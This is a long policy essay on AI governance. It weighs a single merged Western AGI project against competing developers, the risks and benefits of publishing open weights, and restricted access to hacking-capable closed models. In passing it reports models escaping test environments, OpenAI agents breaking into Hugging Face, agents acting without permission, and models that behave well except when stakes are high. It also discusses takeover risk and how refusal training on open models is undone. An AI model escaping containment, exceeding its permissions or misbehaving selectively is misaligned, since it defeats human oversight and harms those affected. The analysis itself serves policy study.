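The merged project might not be faster. Xavier O'Rourke, commenting on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, points out that research speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and debugging. A badly run organisation could make less progress than a well-run one with a tenth of its budget, and a single project would probably be worse run than the best of several competitors. Hadshar tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow development than to speed it up.

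Merging AI developers into one project would clearly concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose the project's misconduct, or to discover that its model was secretly loyal to someone. No Western rival would force it to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, since a president has more time for one project than for five. Hadshar and Davidson accept that good rules could reduce the problem, but they consider rules less reliable than competition, because a government can repeal a rule that makes a monopoly sell, while a company with rivals loses money to them if it stops selling to the public.

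Many supporters want a merger mainly for security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that all American frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the laboratories' own security experts assume the same. He added that security measures that might work would slow the companies down relative to their competitors. Outsiders can't check how far spies have got, but it is plausible that competition discourages companies from adopting such measures.

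A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money and probably the government's best protection, though the government could also protect several companies or order them to protect themselves. A single project would also be a more attractive target, and attackers might strike earlier, before its defences were ready. It could also have more people who might leak than all the companies it replaced, as in Hadshar's example of three laboratories of 100 employees each that become a project of 1,000. Here too Hadshar and Davidson can't tell whether a merger would help or harm security overall, though they think it is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China.

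The original Manhattan Project supports their doubts. Despite its extreme secrecy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was closely based on it.

Hadshar and Davidson call it "very unclear" whether merging AI projects into one would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. They say they could be wrong if it is impossible to secure more than one project, if regulation fails to restrain separate companies, if China is unable to speed up, or if somebody designs a single project that people could trust. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between the two.

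### If AI takeover is likely

Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%. In the forum discussion of their paper, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, one commenter objects that their conclusion depends entirely on this estimate. The commenter argues that concentrated power is a danger only if people still hold it, and that if an AI system takes over, it hardly matters how many companies were developing AI.

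Some made-up numbers show how far this changes the answer. Suppose that, if people keep control of AI, the chance that a small group seizes permanent power is 5% with several companies and 10% with one. Suppose also that a merger raises or lowers the chance of an AI takeover by a tenth. The table gives the total chance of either disaster.

| Chance of AI takeover with several companies | Total risk, several companies | Total risk, merger lowers takeover risk | Total risk, merger raises takeover risk |
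|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 50.5% | 59.5% |

If a merger lowers the takeover risk, it becomes the better choice once that risk exceeds about 36%. If a merger raises the takeover risk, for example because China reacts by cutting corners, it is the worse choice however high the risk is. Hadshar gave essentially this reply, writing that even people who expect a takeover should be unsure about merging because it might worsen the race with China. Pessimism about AI therefore supports a merger only for people who also expect China to react well.

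Another commenter applies Bostrom's urn to AI projects. Every additional project is another draw, and some of the balls are misaligned AI systems. A single bad draw could be fatal, because destroying humanity is easier than protecting it. The commenter concludes that the world should have as few projects as possible and inspect each system carefully. This argument applies even if developers aren't racing each other.

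Davidson answered that one good project might save the rest by finding and sharing a way to make AI safe, or by producing convincing evidence that the usual training methods are dangerous. Suppose each project has an independent 40% chance of making its AI safe.

| Number of projects | Chance of a good outcome if one success is enough | Chance of a good outcome if every project must succeed |
|---|---|---|
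| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 16% |
| 5 | 92% | 1% |

The same projects can look like a great benefit or a near-certain disaster. Davidson thinks the middle column is closer to the truth for now, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons that would end the world. His critic doubts that companies will hand valuable safety methods to their competitors. According to a later comment in the same thread, two projects are probably better than either one or six.

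The strongest criticism of the security analysis is that it compares projects on the same date rather than at the same capability. On any given date, a merged project with pooled chips would have a better model than separate companies, so thieves would want it more. But the harm from a theft depends on what the stolen model can do, not on when it happens. At equal capability, thieves would gain the same from either, and the merged project has better defences, so merging looks safer. The merged project may reach that capability sooner, but one should weigh that effect separately.

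Davidson replied that the merger itself would change China's behaviour. If Washington took the drastic step of combining its whole industry, Beijing would conclude that AGI mattered above everything else and try harder to steal a model than it would if private companies had equally good ones. The commenter found this plausible but noted that it assumes a merger intended to beat China. Beijing would interpret a merger intended to make AI safe differently, though Hadshar considered that kind much less likely. The criticism is right about the prize, and the remaining disagreement rests on a guess about how Beijing would interpret American motives.

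Having several companies also gives a thief more chances to steal a model. One commenter supposes that an attack on a merged project succeeds half the time, while attacks on three companies each succeed a third of the time because the attacker has to divide its effort. The chance of at least one theft is then about 70%. To lower that to 50%, each company would have to cut its risk to about 21%. This assumes that the attacks are independent and that all three models are worth stealing. Hadshar thinks the US government could give very strong protection to between two and five projects.

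Commenters who fear a takeover also see advantages in a project that is slower or easier to stop. A single project could halt everything to investigate a warning sign, and anyone who wanted a pause would have fewer people to persuade. These commenters see the bureaucracy that O'Rourke warns about as partly a benefit. Davidson and Hadshar don't favour slowing down through incompetence, since a badly run project may also do its safety work badly.

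### What 2025 and 2026 add

By early December 2026 no Western government had merged its frontier developers, so the past two years mostly test how separate companies behave.

They did cut corners, as when OpenAI's executives kept to the release schedule despite employees' warnings about unmonitored tests. Models from four companies escaped their test environments, which looks a lot like repeated draws from the urn. But a single project might have had just as many escapes, because it might have run as many tests with the same kind of containment.

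Competition also improved some promises. On the day Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators, OpenAI made the same pledge, though it later gave its assessors much less access. Rivals can copy a promise quickly, and outsiders notice a missing promise more easily than a contract that restricts assessors.

The critic in the forum discussion concluded from models released in 2025 that customers would complain about a dishonest model and use it anyway. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against this, since Altman said users would not have liked the model. But customers can only punish faults they notice, so a model that behaves well in everyday use and misbehaves when the stakes are high would still sell well.

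OpenAI paused work for short periods without an agreement with its rivals, but Pachocki's call for an industry-wide limit suggests he doubts the company could do so for months. A merged project would have no domestic rival, but it would still face competition from China.

One part of the case for several companies looks weaker than it did in 2024. Hadshar and Davidson expected competition to push developers to sell their best models, which would spread power. If Mills's sources are right about the models that Anthropic and OpenAI keep in-house, several companies may keep their best models to themselves just as a single company would. OpenAI did release GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so some pressure to sell remains.

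The US government became more involved with AI companies, restricting some models and asking to see others early, but it did not merge the companies. This supports Hadshar and Davidson, who dispute that a merger is inevitable once a government takes AI seriously. They also argue that rising costs need not leave only one company. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the revenue and both cover their costs.

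One government can put pressure on every company in its territory, so dividing development among five companies there does not create five independent centres of power. Forethought's note on world government argues that if a private company were about to build AGI, its government would probably step in anyway and hastily set up a project. That is a good reason to design a single project in advance, even for people who hope it will never be needed.

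### Safeguards for a single project

The first safeguard is to limit the project's business activities. Hadshar and Davidson suggest restricting its right to earn money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. The pre-training project has the strictest limits. In the forum discussion's version, more than five companies would sell its models, and the project could not charge monopoly prices or shape how people use the technology.

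But the same version lets the project train AI agents to do its own research. The project would therefore have the strongest research agents in the West, and a ban on selling them would not limit its internal use of them. Inspectors would have to watch that use most closely.

Another option is to divide control. In the Intelsat-style plan, the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or which principles it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members. The United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders for these decisions, but could make all others alone. Half the computing power would be outside the United States. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches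 that could disable the data centres.

Forethought concedes that the US government might refuse the switches. In a weaker version, each country would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. Splitting the weights protects only a stored copy. Chips need the weights in usable form to run the model, so whoever controls a working data centre might be able to extract them.

Outside inspection conflicts with secrecy, one of the main reasons for having a single project. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. An AI project would need inspectors with security clearance who answered to someone other than the project's head, such as opposition politicians or allied governments.

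Bostrom would rather have AGI owned privately, by one company or several, and let people and governments around the world buy shares. Shareholders everywhere would then have a reason to oppose a seizure by the US government. He compares this plan with an American state project on a scale of inequality from 0, where everyone has the same share, to 1, where one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92. The state project scores about 0.96 even if every American has an equal stake, because 96% of the world's people have none. His plan would spread wealth and influence somewhat more widely, but the rich would still hold most of the votes, and shareholders would depend on courts to enforce their rights.

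That dependence is the main objection to all these safeguards. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances "once it has huge amounts of power", and they have seen no plan that comes close to answering this. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills during a labour dispute. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later, and he returned the mills. He governed through officials and soldiers who expected him to obey the court, and a leader whose AI could replace those people would have less reason to comply.

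Dividing the hardware among allies is more promising than writing rules the project could ignore, because the project can't train on chips that an ally has switched off. The allies would have to get this control before the project became strong enough to refuse them, and it would last only until the project could make enough chips of its own.

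## Publishing model weights

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone keep a copy, whereas a merger would leave one organisation holding the strongest models. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have published theirs.

### What changes on release

A developer can remove a model's weights from its own website, but it can't delete the copies that other people have downloaded or stop them from passing those copies on. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, improve safeguards as weaknesses appear, ban users and withdraw the model. The model may still refuse harmful requests because of its training, but people who have the weights can often undo that training.

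Once a model's weights are published, anyone can study its internal workings, adapt it and run it without permission. The largest open models need a server full of AI chips, which limits who can run them at first. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within about a year.

Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* explains that a truly open-source model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights. Most models that the press calls open source are only open-weight. With the weights alone, a user can run and modify the model but can't repeat the training or check what went into it. If the developer had trained in a political slant or a hidden loyalty, the user might never find it.

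### The case for release

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), guardrails on American frontier models blocked Hugging Face from using them to investigate, so it used Z.ai's open model, GLM-5.2, instead. An investigator's questions about an attack can look much like an attacker's, and a company running its own copy of a model doesn't have to get them past a provider's filter.

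Privacy is another reason to publish weights. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a developer, and the developer can't change or retire the model while the hospital depends on it. Researchers also need weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's.

Open models are also cheap. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one attempt at a long hacking exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help criminals, but they also attract American companies. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen.

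Supporters also want to avoid depending on a few companies or governments. *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Huang and other technology leaders warned in July that restrictions could weaken cybersecurity and concentrate power among a few closed providers. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs these models, so Huang has an interest in the outcome, but the worry is reasonable. Washington's restrictions on two Anthropic models showed that a government's decision can cut off customers' access to a closed model.

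Open weights make users only partly independent of a model's developer. A downloaded model keeps working but becomes outdated, and its users rely on the developer to publish the next one. Some American officials fear that companies will come to depend on Chinese developers in this way.

### The case against release

The main objection is that nobody supervises how people use an open model. When the British and American government testing institutes evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks, The Decoder reports. Researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios.

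Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed, as OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra showed, but the developer can add filters, notice a persistent attacker and close the attacker's account. The most serious known incidents of 2026 in which agents acted without permission involved closed models, so keeping weights private doesn't prevent loss of control. However, someone can still switch off a closed model, whereas nobody could switch off every copy of an open one.

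Publishing also gives away a developer's lead. Rivals and foreign armed forces get the model at the same time as everyone else, and a company that had hoped to use its lead for safety work can no longer do so. This matters much more for the leading developer than for a company that is already behind, which may partly explain why followers publish more than leaders do.

Flaws in open models are also harder to correct. The developer can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it. Careless users may keep the faulty version for years, and criminals will not install an update that makes the model refuse more often. Skilled users, however, can repair an open model themselves, whereas with a closed service they must wait for the developer.

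### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a method for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst starts with a specific threat, considers the tools and defences that already exist, and asks what the release would add. They found that existing research was not good enough to assess the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

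The answer depends on what counts as already existing. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts at some crime, and 220 would succeed with the help of a new open model.

| What criminals are assumed to have already | Successes without the new model | Successes the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines only | 100 | 120 |
| A closed model with safeguards | 120 | 100 |
| The best existing open model | 200 | 20 |

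The release more than doubles the number of successful crimes under the first measure and raises it by 10% under the last. The last row is the right one for a decision about this one model, because the existing open model will remain available. But it is a poor guide to whether society should allow open releases in general. If ten successive models each raise the number by 10% over the previous one, successful crimes go from 200 to about 519, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

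Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with existing open models. The copy did worse than o3, and in biology it was at most slightly more capable than the open models. Testing the most dangerous version that an outsider might make is the right approach, since the developer has no control over which version people use.

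A developer can also argue that a rival would publish an equally strong model in three months anyway, so its own release adds only three months of harm. But the rival can make the same argument, and if both act on it, each makes the other's prediction come true.

### How far open models lag behind

Closed models give some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. Epoch AI estimated how far open models lagged behind on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. It compared each day's best open model with earlier models and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

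Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers have tuned them to the public ones, and developers of closed models don't always release their best models.

In a separate study of hacking, AISI gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and it did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it ten times on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it used only a few networks, and they had no active defenders. AISI also did little to maximize the open models' performance, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly.

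Two other estimates are similar. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research, in a study with 291 tasks, put the lag in offensive cyber ability at about 5.7 months. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, by then the leading open model for hacking, was six to seven months behind.

| Measurement | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
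| AISI, short tasks | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | Hacking | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier estimated four to eight months from external data. But Epoch's general estimate rose from three months to four, and its October figure for hacking is at the upper end of AISI's range.

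Developers' own scores can make open models' lag behind closed ones look shorter than it is. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws. That result is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figure of a six to seven month lag. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had judged that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was probably the best open model for hacking at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

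### What the biology trial can show

For biology, the best evidence comes from a laboratory experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without guidance on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus.

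In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%) and usually got further through the steps of each task. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

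The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people finished. It therefore can't rule out a moderate effect on the whole sequence. The tasks also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps together, all of which a real attacker would have to do. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes.

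Its baseline was the internet alone, so it measured all the help that unfiltered AI added. Publishing weights could add at most about that much, and less if criminals could already get similar help from closed models. This is fairly reassuring for models of mid-2025.

The trial is much less reassuring about later models. The strongest model the participants had was GPT-5, which arrived during the trial and scores 150.0 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 151.6. The index measures general ability and the difference is within the margin of error, but open models have evidently caught up with those in the trial. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. If an open model reaches that level, users will be able to run it without safeguards. Hong and colleagues warn against using their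 results as a worst-case estimate.

### What defenders can do with a few months

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. If open models continue to trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, an open model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. It could take longer, because AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed ones made in April 2026.

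In the meantime, defenders with access to the closed model can use it to find flaws in their own software, fix them and get people to install the fixes. If they fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, 41% will be left after four months and 21% after seven. Three extra months would roughly halve the flaws attackers could find with the open model.

Publishing a fix for a software flaw can also reveal the flaw to attackers. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a security fix before users receive the update that contains it. Epoch AI's researchers found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with an open model like this doesn't need to discover the flaw. Software companies would have to deliver a fix almost as soon as they publish it, or keep it private until the update is ready.

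Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both have a point. Four months' warning is useful to a browser maker but not to a hospital with old equipment, and it would be nearly useless against a new pathogen.

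A developer can lengthen the warning by holding back its weights. Z.ai kept GLM-5.3's weights private for two weeks in August while selected security partners used the model. At the repair rate above, only about a tenth of the remaining flaws would be fixed in two weeks, and nearly half in three months. Such a delay works only until another developer publishes a model as good, so a long delay would need agreement among the main open developers, most of which are Chinese.

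### Safeguards meant to survive release

Since people can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, researchers have looked for safeguards that are harder to remove. The most promising is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text related to biological threats and training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models knew little about biological threats and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to train the knowledge back in, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much training as models with earlier safeguards did.

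The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. They were also small by current standards, and a much stronger model might work out some of what the filter had removed. Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because a model that is good at finding ordinary programming mistakes will also be good at finding security flaws.

Another approach is to train a model so that later harmful training fails. Early results looked good, but researchers who retested some of these defences found them much less durable than the original tests suggested. AISI concludes that no current method guarantees safety, though combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

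As a compromise, a developer could filter dangerous biology out of the training data, publish the resulting model's weights, and offer an unfiltered version to vetted scientists through a closed service. Vaccine researchers would lose some of the convenience of open weights, but most other users would hardly notice the difference.

### The rules in Europe, America and China

The EU AI Act exempts some open models from its documentation duties, but not from its duties on copyright and training content. According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model doesn't qualify for the exemption if its licence restricts who may use it, so Llama's special condition for very large companies would probably disqualify it.

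The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. Several strong open models fall below that threshold, including Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24 operations and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 4.2 × 10^24, by Epoch's estimates. Kimi K2.5 nevertheless scores 148 on Epoch's index, far above the 126 of the original GPT-4, which took 2.1 × 10^25. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but doing so after release wouldn't make much difference, because the Commission can order a company to recall a model but can't erase the copies people have already downloaded.

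No US federal law stops a developer from publishing weights. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, August 2026) reported that the White House's voluntary programme for testing models before release also leaves out American open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) adds that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Open models might face review later if there is a breakthrough in their capabilities, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026).

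This exemption is backwards in one respect, because testing before release matters most when the release can't be undone. It is defensible as long as American open models remain well behind the closed models that officials have already tested. If an open model caught up, the government might learn what the model could do only after its weights were public.

American officials worry more about Chinese open models. They have discussed making companies disclose their use of these models, but Hindustan Times reports that they have stopped short of restrictions. Two Republican committee chairs want to bar federal agencies and contractors from using them, according to HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*. Such a ban might reduce American dependence on China, but it wouldn't keep the models from criminals. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce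 the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help after developers have lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

China's Interim Measures apply to services for the public, so they cover a chatbot built on an open model but don't require a separate licence to publish weights. The government has also encouraged open-source AI in its industrial plans. So a developer whose chatbot faces a strict check on what it tells Chinese users can still publish the underlying model for people abroad to change as they like.

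### Who publishes and who objects

Meta used to be the leading corporate advocate of open models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that they were good for developers, Meta and the world. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta still publishes some models, but Epoch lists Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through a service.

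Chinese developers now dominate open releases, although they keep some models closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Z.ai defends publishing weights on security grounds, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield", and says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws. It acknowledges that it can't control how people modify or use GLM-5.3 once the weights are public.

The main corporate critics sell closed models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Hsiao (2026), in *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI*, mentions a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for tighter controls. Their warnings match their interests, just as Huang's optimism matches Nvidia's. Ahmed (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s five-page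 statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*, links Huang's latest defence of open models to keeping Nvidia's software platform relevant.

Huang's side has the advantage in Washington. Earlier in 2026 he wrote a letter urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions". Microsoft, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also signed it, but Anthropic declined. According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, Amodei objected that "sufficiently capable" models could help people use public information to spread infectious diseases. On 24 November the White House repeated its "strong support" for open-weight models.

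"Premature" and "sufficiently capable" leave room for agreement, since Huang could accept a restriction at some level of danger and Amodei could accept publication below it. Neither term defines that level. Governments could set it for biology by testing closed models, which show what open ones may be able to do some months later. They would have to decide before an open model matched the closed ones.

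## Restricted access to closed models and to chips

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can offer different abilities to different people and change the terms later, whereas publishing the weights gives everyone the same model permanently. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) described the first approach as controlled, arm's-length interaction with an AI system instead of handing over the software. The developer limits what people can do with the system and prevents them from modifying it to bypass those limits. Shevlane argued that this works best when the model runs in the cloud, because users don't receive a copy of the software.

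Developers now combine several ways of controlling access to closed models. Anyone can use a public version that is filtered to refuse dangerous requests. Users who pass an identity check are refused less often. A selected-user programme admits only people or organisations that the developer has approved. Under staged access, the developer starts with such a group and admits more users as defences improve.

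In 2019, OpenAI staged the release of its language model GPT-2, publishing four sizes over nine months because it feared a flood of disinformation. Society adjusted to much stronger models soon afterwards. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in 2026 to that episode, but says Anthropic's caution may be justified. The comparison is partly unfair because the fears about GPT-2 were mostly speculative, while Mythos had found thousands of real software flaws.

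### Why developers check who is asking

A filter alone works badly when attackers are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a filter blocks 99% of attackers' requests and 1% of everyone else's. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 from attackers and about 10,000 from innocent people. A better filter helps only up to a point, because a defender's request can be identical to an attacker's. Knowing who the user is adds information that the request does not contain.

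Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Everyone could use Fable, but only a small group of security organisations could use Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. Blocked requests went to an older, weaker model.

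### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic began with narrower access. In early April it offered Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, with no public version. Partners paid $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, although Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits.

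On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and required them to meet its security requirements. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners could use the model to search their code for flaws, write fixes and simulate attacks.

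Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model's estimate was 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as estimated. If the 62% rate held for all 6,202, the scan would have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

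By mid-November the current version was Mythos 5.2, open to vetted security teams and life scientists who apply through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The model costs about a third as much per token as Mythos Preview did. By default, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels, Blue and Red. Blue removes the external filters that screen requests about security, but the model is still trained to refuse the riskiest ones. Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for hacking. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares responses to a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them for ordinary customers and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available through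 Red, complied with 95%.

A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers who first got GPT-6 Astra's full hacking ability included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name those organisations. In late November OpenAI was still working on extending that ability to Blue users. The levels differed as follows.

| Access | Who can get it | GPT-6 Astra | Specialised hacking models | Intended work |
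|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Customers in general | Ordinary safeguards | None | Secure programming and general defence |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Ordinary safeguards | None | Ranking flaws, studying malware, responding to attacks |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber after a further approval | Simulated break-ins and building working attacks |

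To be eligible for Blue access, an individual must be an adult with a paid account, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Eligibility doesn't guarantee access, because OpenAI also weighs the intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. Members may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers.

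Less is known about Daybreak's results than about Glasswing's. OpenAI's own researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to search the core of a popular operating system and found over 400 flaws that could give an intruder greater control. The August announcement gives no total for what customers found or fixed. It relies instead on a testimonial from the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security firm, who said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved in weeks.

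### Who cut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide three days after releasing them, in response to a US government directive. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. The restriction also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched the models off for Americans too. It described Fable as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models remained available.

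A report by Amazon researchers triggered the ban on Fable. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If so, banning Fable did little to keep that ability from attackers. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration maintained the company had not taken the concerns seriously.

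On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable returned on 1 July. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to restore Mythos to its other partners, including foreign ones. It had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and a large allocation of computing power.

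The letter's legal basis was shaky. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The department had also advised, in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to.

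Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed the order that asks companies to show the government powerful models early. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) makes this voluntary, lets developers work with officials to choose the other early users, and states that nothing in the section on releases authorises a mandatory licence. Lutnick instead imposed one under older export laws. Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure, which makes the procedure much less voluntary.

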